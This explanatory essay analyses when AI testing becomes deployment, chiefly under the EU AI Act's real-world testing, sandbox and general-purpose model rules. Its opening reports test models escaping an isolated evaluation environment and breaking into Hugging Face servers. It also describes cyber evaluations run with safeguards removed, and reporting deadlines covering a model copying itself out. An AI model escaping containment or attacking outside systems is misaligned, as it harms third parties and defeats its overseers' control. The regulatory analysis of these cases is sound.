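# Testing or Deploying an AI System: Where Regulation Draws the Line

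## What testing and deploying mean, and what depends on the difference

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguish testing a system from deploying it, and most of the duties they impose start at deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Which rules applied to OpenAI when the break-in happened?

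Ordinary laws, such as those on hacking or negligence, make no general exception for tests. Rules written specifically for AI often do, but the exceptions differ. The EU AI Act exempts most testing done before a company puts a system on the market or into use, but it does not exempt tests in the real world. In California, New York and Illinois, laws on the largest models treat a model as deployed, with some exceptions, when its developer makes it available to someone outside the company. California also issues one permit for testing driverless cars on public roads and a later one for offering them to the public. The same activity can therefore count as testing under one of these schemes and as deployment by the standard of another.

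### Models, systems, agents and evaluations

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, now mostly by using patterns learned from data. Developers combine it with other components to make a system that people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

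An agent is a system set up to pursue a goal in steps, with little human help. Software around the model gives it tools such as a browser, a memory or a command line. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. An agent's mistakes can affect anything its tools can reach, including a great deal of other people's property if it has an internet connection, whereas a chatbot's mistakes reach whoever is reading the answer.

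An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model or system can do, where it is weak and what effects it might have. Many evaluations resemble written exams, but an agentic evaluation gives the model tools and a task to carry out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common type in cybersecurity, the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester invents a scenario and tells the model that another machine on the network holds a secret, known as the flag. The model's task is to break into that machine and bring back the flag, using any method that works. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with 40 such challenges in February 2025. By July 2026 it had 141,006 evaluation runs to examine in a single review. Fortune (2026) explains that a run is one test session whose actions the developer logs.

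Developers often run these tests with some safeguards switched off so that they can measure what the model is able to do. A released model usually has two layers of protection. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and the company runs monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous activity) around it. If all of these are on and the model fails to break into its target, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a safeguard blocked it. The developer needs to know which, because it uses the answer to decide what safeguards the released version should have.

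Developers vary in how many safeguards they remove for testing. In the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed, the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training; for some other tests the company uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training as well. OpenAI turned off its production classifiers and used models with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks. Anthropic says that removing safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It also reports that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. A model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than at any time after release, and duties that begin at release begin when the model is best protected.

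Containment means an isolated test environment, which engineers call a sandbox. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these environments are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses and restrict both the code it can run and its effects on the outside world. Regulators use the same word for something else. In the amended EU AI Act, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulatory sandbox is a scheme that a public authority sets up so that a company can develop or test an innovative system for a limited time, on an agreed plan and under supervision. The plan may include tests in real-world conditions, so a system in a regulatory sandbox is not necessarily isolated from the outside world.

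A contained evaluation is meant to run wholly inside an isolated test environment. In a live-network evaluation, the model's actions can reach systems belonging to people outside the test, whether or not anyone planned it. OpenAI designed a contained evaluation that became a live-network one. Cutting every connection can make a test less realistic, and developers have reason to want realistic tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": AI systems often do well in controlled settings and worse in real conditions. Anthropic asks how to weigh the realism that internet access brings against the risk.

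### What starts a legal duty

A legal duty starts with an event that lawyers call a trigger. Hiring somebody, for example, triggers an employer's duties over wages and workplace safety, but few duties apply while the employer is only considering it.

Many AI laws impose duties when a developer releases a system. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the rules of the EU, California and New York with a proposed federal law. They note that California and New York require a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model (a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train). A developer that never deploys the model doesn't have to publish the report. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops first and deploys later, that the danger comes from use outside the company,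 and that duties begin when the product enters the market.

Release also has the practical advantage of being visible to everyone. Users complain, researchers probe the product, and journalists write about it, so a regulator finds out whether or not the company cooperates. A model used only inside the company produces no such signals.

But regulators in other industries do not wait until a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point to American drug companies, which must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, and to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. A first trial in human patients is clearly a test, and the regulator oversees it as one. So calling something a test does not settle whether it should be free of oversight. Legislators chose to exempt much AI testing, and they could have chosen otherwise.

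The period before release can also be long. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. The prototype in the Hugging Face case had no planned release, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to it.

Other triggers exist, sometimes within the same statute. In the Californian provision that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident (one of four kinds of event that the law lists) within 15 days of discovering it. That provision does not require the model to have been released. Whether AI law "applied" to a developer during a test therefore depends on which duty is in question.

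Agents raise a further difficulty for any law whose obligations start at a single event, such as release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that evaluating agents takes different methods from evaluating ordinary models, and that approval cannot be a one-time decision because agents need to be re-assessed as they operate. A single check at release cannot prevent problems during testing or account for what an agent does later in use.

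Some people in policy circles now also doubt that release should be the main trigger for regulation. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on internal pre-release deployment, training and containment among ten gaps in its arrangements. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have intensified a debate in the EU over who should be responsible for harm that AI agents cause during testing.

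### Four markers of deployment

Definitions of "deployment" differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as putting a system into operational use, whether the users are customers or the developer's own staff. The state laws on frontier models use "deploy" only when the users are outsiders, and "internal use" when they are the developer's own staff.

The EU AI Act relies mainly on two other phrases, "placing on the market", roughly the first commercial offer in the Union, and "putting into service", the first supply for use, which can include the provider's own use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) read "putting into service" as referring to internal deployment, and note that commercialisation is only one form of deployment. But Pistillo, after reviewing the arguments on both sides, calls it an open question whether the Act covers a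 developer's use of its own models. The Act's term "deployer" is also potentially confusing, because it means the organisation that uses a system rather than the one that makes it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm, the bank is the deployer and the software firm is the provider.

The legal difference between testing and deploying an AI system can depend on any of four facts: who receives the system, where it acts, what the activity is for, and who is exposed to it.

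Who receives the system is the easiest of these markers to check. By this marker, a developer has deployed a model if paying customers can log in to it, but not if only staff can, however heavily they use it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, relies almost entirely on this marker. Kwon and Casper quote its definition of deploying as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and point out that the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would give regulators no power over a system that stays in-house. The marker can also miss effects that agents have on outsiders. If a model breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger is affected without receiving the model, so the break-in doesn't count as deployment.

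Driverless cars show most plainly how place matters. A company that drives its prototype around a private track is clearly testing. On a public street, the same car is among people who have nothing to do with the company, and California requires a permit. The EU AI Act also uses place. Its exemption for testing before release does not cover real-world testing, which, under the definition in Osborne Clarke's text, takes place "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". Place is harder to determine for software. A model can run in a locked data centre while its actions affect a server on another continent, and it is not obvious which location should count.

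The EU Act uses purpose to exclude systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A university group that trains a model only to study how deceptive behaviour arises is doing research, whereas a company whose agent writes its billing software is using the system for ordinary work. Many activities do both, though. Kwon and Casper observe that a system that automates part of a company's research does a useful job and also supplies data for its own improvement. Judging purpose also depends heavily on the developer's own account of what it was doing.

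A test can also affect people who never use the system. An employer that tries out a system for ranking job applications may call the exercise a pilot, but if the applicants are real, a bad ranking can lose them jobs. The EU Act defines "subjects", the people who take part in real-world testing, and the informed consent they can give. Those concepts suit people who know that a test is going on, but the owner of a server that an agent comes across during a test has no chance to consent.

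The markers often disagree about the same activity. The table applies each of them alone, without the exceptions that actual statutes add.

| Activity | Who receives the system | Where it acts | What it is for | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff put exam questions to an unreleased model | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Staff use an unreleased model to write the company's software | Test | Test | Deployment | Test |
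| An outside laboratory evaluates the model in an isolated test environment | Deployment | Test | Test | Test |
| A company tries an empty driverless car on a public road | Test | Deployment | Test | Deployment |
| An agent under evaluation acts on a stranger's server | Test | Deployment | Test | Deployment |

Legislators can use one marker, such as purpose, to make exceptions to another, such as receipt. The state laws on frontier models do not treat handing a model over mainly for evaluation as deployment, even though the outside laboratory receives the model.

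The car and the agent match in every column. Neither has gone to a customer, both are being run to produce data, and both can harm a bystander. They differ in that the car company chooses its road, whereas OpenAI had set out to keep its models off the internet. Still, their similarity is the main reason rules for road vehicles can help with a dispute about language models.

Any marker a legislature picks risks some kind of mistake. Kwon and Casper warn that a narrow exemption for research burdens legitimate work, while a broad one encourages companies to game it. One alternative they sketch would start duties based on what a system does: whether the organisation relies on the system's work, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. An evaluation with the classifiers off would meet the last criterion immediately. Regulators would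 mostly have to rely on developers to report these facts. A mechanical threshold, such as a limit on the total computing a system may use in operation before duties begin, would be easier to verify but might not match the danger closely.

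## The EU AI Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in the real world

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development carried out before an AI system is released. A company can train a program to rank job applications, run it on invented CVs and discard ten bad versions without incurring any obligations under the Act. Other EU law still applies, including data protection law if the company uses personal data, even in an early experiment. The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption.

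Article 3(57), in the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke publishes, defines a real-world test as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the same definition, running the test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if the provider meets all the conditions in Article 57, which governs regulatory sandboxes, or in Article 60, which governs tests outside them.

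A real-world test falls between laboratory work and release. The Act applies to it, but the provider must meet only the conditions attached to the test, not everything the Act requires of a finished high-risk product. "High-risk" covers two groups of systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws.

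Genicot and Moraes (2025) explain in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* that a provider can test a high-risk system on real people without first carrying out a conformity assessment. In that assessment, the provider shows, usually by checking its own work, that the system meets the Act's requirements. The bans in Article 5 still apply during a test, so a company cannot, for example, test a system that infers employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

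A provider that never asks for approval, or lets the trial run for two years, loses Article 3(57)'s assurance that the trial is not a release. The trial does not automatically become a release; whether it is one depends on the ordinary definitions. Putting into service includes supplying a system to a deployer for first use for its intended purpose, and an employer that picks real candidates with a ranking tool is using it for that purpose. An unapproved trial of that kind would therefore usually be a release, with a release's duties. It would also breach Article 60, whether or not it counted as a release.

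A court would have good reason to reject the argument that, under the definition, a trial that doesn't meet the conditions isn't "testing in real-world conditions" and so falls under the exemption for ordinary testing. If that argument were right, a company would gain more freedom by ignoring the regulator than by applying to it.

The Act does not clearly cover some trials. Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems, but Article 2(8) excludes real-world tests of any system from the exemption for pre-release testing. Genicot and Moraes ask whether a company may test an ordinary chatbot on the public outside a sandbox, and find no answer in the Act. This probably matters little, because few duties apply to an ordinary chatbot even after release. The term "intended purpose" is also much easier to apply to a recruitment tool than to a general-purpose model.

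### Getting approval for a trial on 300 applicants

For example, a software company might build a tool that ranks job applications and want to try it on 300 people applying to one employer, over four months starting in February 2028. Hiring is an Annex III use, so the company, as the provider, could use Article 60. The employer would be the prospective deployer. The amended wording of the rules they would have to follow is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*.

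The company starts by writing a real-world testing plan. Under Article 3(53), the plan describes the test's objectives and method, the area, people and period it covers, and how the company will monitor, organise and conduct it. Here the plan would specify the employer, the vacancies, the 300 applicants and the four months. It would also explain how the company will check how well the ranking works and whether it treats men and women alike.

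The company submits its plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, in the country where the test will happen. A trial in three countries presumably needs three approvals. The authority has to approve both the plan and the test itself. If it does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved, but only where national law recognises approval by silence. Elsewhere, the company has to wait for a decision.

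Next comes registration in an EU database, under a number that identifies the test across the Union. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration* lists the five items that the company files and keeps up to date:

- the identification number
- the names and contact details of the provider and the deployers involved
- a short description of the system and its intended purpose
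- a summary of the testing plan
- information on any suspension or termination of the test

The information required for registration does not include test results. For systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry goes into a secure section closed to the public. A separate registration rule applies to critical infrastructure.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in the EU to run such a test. The provider may send test data abroad only with the safeguards required by EU law. It must also tell the employer everything relevant to deciding whether to take part, provide instructions for use, and sign an agreement with the employer on who is responsible for what. The test must still undergo any ethical review that EU or national law requires.

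A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more. Genicot and Moraes write that the authority must authorise this extension, but the article only requires the provider to give notice in advance and explain why it needs the time. Four months is well within the limit, but if all 300 applications have come in after ten weeks and the company has its data, it should stop then.

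Two conditions govern the employer's day-to-day use of the tool. Both companies must oversee the test through people with the right qualifications, training and authority, which rules out a junior recruiter who is not allowed to depart from the ranking. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is the hardest condition to meet in hiring. A recruiter can ignore a score, but a rejection is hard to reverse once the employer has given the job to somebody else. The safest design is to have a person review every low-ranked application before any rejection goes out, or to have recruiters draw up their own shortlist before comparing it with the tool's.

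### What the applicants have to agree to

Each of the 300 applicants must give informed consent before taking part. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* lists what the company must first explain to them concisely and clearly. This includes the test's nature, aims and conditions, any inconvenience it may cause them, and how long they will take part. The company must also tell them how to ask for the tool's output to be reversed, the test's identification number and whom to contact. Applicants must know that they may refuse or leave at any time, without giving a reason and without being disadvantaged. The company must date and record each consent and give the applicant a copy. This consent does not count as consent under data protection law.

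An applicant who withdraws from the test can ask the company to delete their personal data immediately and permanently. Withdrawing does not affect what the company has already done. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability are entitled to appropriate protection. For a hiring tool, that might mean checking how it handles a CV with a long gap due to illness.

A job applicant who needs the work may suspect that refusing consent looks bad, whatever the form promises. If 60 of the 300 applicants refuse, the employer has to assess them some other way and make sure that refusing doesn't disadvantage them. The company's data then covers only people who agreed to let software rank them, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect the result.

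Another gap in the duty is that it protects only people who participate in the test. If an applicant refuses to take part and the job goes to a rival whom the tool mistakenly ranked first, he has lost out because of a system that never assessed his application. The promise of no detriment arguably covers him, but he would struggle to show what happened.

The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, so a private employer cannot use it. An authority can test a system without consent when seeking it would make the test impossible, as it might if the police wanted to try a system that detects certain behaviour in a crowd. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. Read literally, the ban on negative effects prevents the police from acting against someone because of an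 alert from the system.

### When the test goes wrong

While the trial runs, the market surveillance authority can demand information, inspect the company remotely or on site without warning, and check how the company is conducting the test. The company must report any serious incident to the authority. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, none of which a ranking tool is likely to cause. But it also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the company discovers in the sixth week that its tool has been unlawfully marking women down for warehouse jobs, it very likely has to report this as a serious incident.

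Reporting isn't enough. The company has to fix the problem at once. If it can't, it suspends the test until it can, or ends it. It also needs a procedure, ready in advance, for promptly recalling the system if the test ends this way. It notifies the authority of a suspension or termination, and also of the final outcomes of the test. (If the company built both the tool and the general-purpose model underneath it, incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office instead, under a change made in 2026. Article 60 still sends the testing plan to the national authority.)

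Under Article 60(9), the provider is liable under ordinary EU and national liability law for damage it causes during the test, even if the authority approved the test. The paragraph creates no new right to compensation, so a wronged applicant needs a claim that existing law already recognises. Genicot and Moraes ask whether a company in a sandbox has a defence if it kept to its plan, where liability depends on fault. The question seems just as open for real-world tests. If the company does have a defence, the quality of the authority's review matters a great deal to applicants, and tacit approval after 30 days without a reply is a poor substitute for that review.

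### The same trial inside a regulatory sandbox

The company could instead apply for a place in a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. It would agree a sandbox plan with the authority, which would supervise the work, advise the company on what the Act requires and help it identify risks. At the end, the company can ask for written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report. These documents give limited help in a later conformity assessment. In November 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. According to its recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval for the market or create a presumption that the system complies.

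The company must still comply with Article 60 if it tests its high-risk system in the real world inside a sandbox. Genicot and Moraes show that Article 76(2) requires this, even though the headings of Articles 60 and 61 refer to tests "outside AI regulatory sandboxes". The 300 applicants would still have to consent. However, the authority can waive the six-month limit, and the Act sets no fixed length for the sandbox itself.

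Sandboxes come from financial regulation, where they offer firms much more than they do under the AI Act. Genicot and Moraes trace them to the Philippines in 2004, where the central bank relaxed its rules so that two telecoms companies could try out mobile money. It issued formal guidelines five years later. A financial firm normally needs a licence before it can trade, so a sandbox that waives the licence is a large benefit. Most providers under the AI Act can assess their own systems and put them on sale without a licence, so a sandbox has little of that sort to waive.

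A company that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not receive administrative fines for breaches of the Act. Genicot and Moraes doubt that this protection is worth much, because most of the Act's duties begin at release, after the sandbox has ended, which leaves little to fine. The protection might matter more under other laws, such as data protection law, because it extends to them when their regulators took part in supervising the sandbox. But Genicot and Moraes also doubt whether the AI Act can stop those regulators from issuing fines under other laws. In a June 2025 report for FARI, a research institute in Brussels, Genicot argues that legislators would have to amend those laws for the protection to work.

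Sandboxes also relax the rules on reusing personal data. Article 59 allows participants to develop and test certain systems with personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as public health, energy or transport, so a commercial hiring tool would be unlikely to qualify. Anonymous or synthetic data must also be inadequate for the task.

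Cost and access might decide a small firm's choice. Under the November rules, small and medium-sized companies get priority and normally pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's actual costs of their participation.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The law described so far is the Act as a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI left it. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before Article 60 began to apply. (Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date.)

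Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III. The amendment extends it to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which are covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I. Any testing rules in those laws still apply, so a company with an AI-based medical device must still follow the rules on medical trials even if its plan is approved under Article 60.

Different rules apply to products under Section B of Annex I, which lists mostly transport laws, on aviation, road vehicles, rail and shipping. The amendment moved machinery there from Section A. The AI Act barely applies to these products directly, because the EU intends to write equivalent requirements into the transport and machinery laws themselves. In the meantime, the new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of these products. A state that wants to do so adopts its own framework and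 notifies the Commission before using it. If a state doesn't adopt one, companies can't test there under this article. The Commission had instead proposed what Taylor Wessing, a law firm, described as a voluntary agreement between the Commission and interested member states, which would set the testing conditions.

*Art. 60a AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu) requires national frameworks to include most of Article 60's conditions, including the time limit, informed consent, qualified oversight, incident reports and liability. They need not require registration in the EU database or reversible outputs. The second omission makes sense because a vehicle's braking cannot be undone. The company and the authority must also agree on the testing plan, so 30 days of silence from the authority would not count as approval.

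The drafters seem to have missed a cross-reference. They added a line to Article 76, on how authorities supervise tests, so that its references to Article 60 also cover Article 60a. But they did not change Article 3(57), which still protects only tests that meet the conditions of Article 57 or 60. On a strict reading, a company that fully complies with a national framework under Article 60a has no assurance that its test won't count as a release. The omission probably matters little for now, because few of the Act's duties apply to these products.

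The amendment also moves the deadline for each member state to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states, from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The AI Office may set up a sandbox for systems it supervises. Until a national authority opens its sandbox, testing under Article 60 may be a company's only option.

The amendment also delays the main duties on high-risk systems, a change that matters more to a company deciding whether to test at all. For systems in Annex III, the start moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products under Annex I, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The start date of Article 60 does not change. In early 2027, the software company would therefore need a plan, an approval, a registration and 300 consents to run its trial, but it could sell the finished tool to the employer without yet having to meet any of the main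 high-risk duties. A type of system that is lawfully on the market before those duties begin also stays exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly.

For sixteen months, the Act therefore imposes more obligations on a careful trial than on a release. A company that considered only those obligations would skip the test, though discrimination and data protection law apply in both cases, and a responsible company may want the evidence that a proper test produces. Article 60 probably applies without Article 6, because it refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III". One could argue, however, that it has nothing to apply to yet, because Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Either way, the regime won't have its intended effect on hiring tools before December 2027.

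### A testing plan without a template

Article 60(1) requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts, a form of detailed secondary legislation, that specify what a testing plan must contain. By early December 2026 none seems to have appeared. The November regulation on sandboxes mentions real-world testing but has a different legal basis from these acts. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), noted in March that the draft was based on Article 58(1), which concerns sandboxes. The final recitals cover real-world tests only inside a sandbox.

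The missing act does not obviously block a test. A company can draft its plan from the list in Article 3(53), and Article 60 does not make approval depend on the Commission acting first. But neither the company nor the authority knows how much detail is enough, so one authority may accept a short plan while another rejects a much longer one. Before Parliament adopted the amendment, Taylor Wessing reported uncertainty about the exact procedure and concern that Article 60's long list of requirements defeats its purpose of encouraging innovation.

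It is also unclear whether any authority has yet approved a test under Article 60, either expressly or by not responding. By the start of December 2026, the article had applied for only four months, and a request filed on the first day could not have been approved the second way before September.

There is more practical experience with sandboxes. Genicot and Moraes report that Spain launched a pilot sandbox in 2022 that was open to high-risk systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says this early experience helped the Spanish regulator publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. It does not show how Article 60 works for a company that applies on its own.

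### Do the two instruments fit together?

Under the amended Article 57(5), a company that tests in the real world from inside a sandbox needs only one document, because the sandbox plan incorporates the testing plan. According to the amendment's recitals, this change is meant to simplify procedure. It resolves one of the objections Genicot and Moraes raised before the amendment, that it was unclear whether such a company needed separate plans for the sandbox and the test.

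Their larger complaint still stands. They think sandboxes mainly give companies legal guidance, while real-world testing mainly removes a legal barrier to market entry. A company that believes its system is nearly ready will prefer to test outside a sandbox, because it's faster and involves less contact with the regulator. The public then learns less, because a test outside a sandbox produces only the short entry in the EU database. For sandboxes, authorities publish annual reports, or at least summaries, and can publish exit reports if the participant agrees. The Act also doesn't require the market surveillance authority to involve any other regulator, even the data protection authority, although a trial like the one on 300 applicants consists almost entirely of processing personal data.

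This criticism is persuasive about learning but weaker about protection, because Article 60 applies both inside and outside the sandbox, and the authority's power to inspect doesn't depend on a friendly relationship with the company. Outside the sandbox, job applicants do lose the benefit of a regulator having discussed the design with the company before the system receives any CVs. In countries where a test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond, there may be no regulator who has looked at the design at all.

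Genicot and Moraes also find the time limit too tight for some projects. They cite a World Bank study of 73 financial sandboxes, in which tests ran from three months to two years and more than two-thirds lasted at least a year. Smart-city trials take longer. SmartSantander ran for four years, and Ruggedised, a project across six European cities, ran for five. A hiring trial fits easily into six months, but a trial of a traffic-control system that has to be tested in every season barely fits into twelve. A consortium testing several systems would also have to apply for each one separately. The authority can waive the time limit inside a sandbox, which partly addresses the problem for companies that are admitted to one.

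The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also warns that national authorities will have unequal resources and that companies might deliberately choose the sandbox with the least strict authority. The November regulation partly responds to this concern. Under its recitals, authorities across the EU should use the same selection criteria and templates, and depart from the templates only where a project strictly needs it. Shared criteria and templates won't give a small authority more inspectors, however, and there is no common template yet for tests outside sandboxes.

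The law firm Taylor Wessing complains that Article 60 requires too much of companies, while the scholars Genicot and Moraes worry that it draws companies away from closer supervision. Both could be right, because the burdens are mostly paperwork and consent, and the gaps are in what the authority has to do with the paperwork. A detailed act on testing plans could ease both problems by specifying what companies should write and what authorities should check. It could not make an authority answer within 30 days, because the rule on what happens if it doesn't is in Article 60 itself, which only the EU's legislators can change.

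## When EU duties begin for general-purpose models

Article 60 covers systems built for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants. The models that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them have no single use. The EU AI Act deals with such models in a separate chapter, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office.

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and developers can build it into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold. The provider of a general-purpose model must document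 it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Computing used for evaluations does not count. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the EU threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission will not accept the provider's safeguards as a reason. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

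Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

### The Act's text and the Commission's life cycle

Under recital 97, the duties on model providers should apply once the model is on the market. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Here, the articles support the recital. Article 2(1) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the market, and for AI systems it also covers companies that put them into service. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. On this wording,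 a company that has not released a model is not yet its provider and has no duties under Article 55 for that model.

The duty to notify the Commission is an exception, because it can fall due before the model exists. A company must notify within two weeks of its model reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies usually know in advance, because they plan such training and reserve the computing for it well ahead. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties on model providers, including notification, relate to development despite Article 2(8).

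Recitals 114 and 115 call for risk reduction and security along a model's "entire lifecycle". In its guidelines, the Commission dates that life cycle from the start of the large pre-training run and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from that point.

The code of practice takes the same approach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a commitment to "only proceed with the development" of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. The code's commitment on serious incidents, discussed in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal, also covers the whole life cycle.

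| Duty | Start under the Act's text | Start under the guidelines or the code |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | The same, with an estimate due before pre-training |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Release | Start of the large pre-training run |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Release | Start of the large pre-training run, where appropriate |
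| Report serious incidents | Release | No start date in the guidelines; the whole life cycle in the code |
| Send the AI Office a report on the model's safety | No such duty | Before release, under the code |

The two approaches are easy to reconcile for a model that its developer plans to release. Developers cannot properly evaluate a frontier model on the day they launch it, so a duty to have assessed its risks by then means starting earlier. For models still in training, the guidelines refer to companies training them "with a view to placing" them on the market, which does not describe a research prototype with no planned release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

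The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that follows the narrower reading would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Recital 97 and a developer's own use

Recital 97 exempts a company from the model duties if it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. The next sentence of the recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, appears to remove much of this exemption for the largest models, because those with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant duties.

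The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the Union. By this standard, a developer that runs its customer support on an unreleased model would have placed it on the market, even though no customer received the model. This is a broad reading of "placing on the market", which the Act defines in terms of supply in the course of a commercial activity.

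Pistillo reaches a similar result by a different argument. Developers normally connect a model to tools to get useful work from it, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A provider can put a system into service for its own use, so the Act would cover the model inside an unreleased coding agent that a developer's engineers in Dublin use every day. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act could cover a company's internal use of narrow systems but not its internal use of more capable general ones.

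An evaluation does not easily fit either route. A system goes into service when somebody first uses it for its intended purpose, and developers do not usually build a model to break into a test machine. The test may also run entirely outside the Union.

The condition about people's rights is harder to dismiss. If an agent under evaluation copies personal data from a stranger's server, the developer's use of the model has affected somebody's rights, and the exemption for internal processes no longer applies. By the Commission's standard, the developer may even have placed the model on the market. But it would be odd to count an accident the developer was trying to prevent as placing the model on the market, and a court might well hold only that the exemption no longer applied.

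### How fast a company must report

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the code turns this into deadlines. BCLP, a law firm, gives the two shortest: two days for critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the scheme that Samwald and colleagues set out, the time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
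- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

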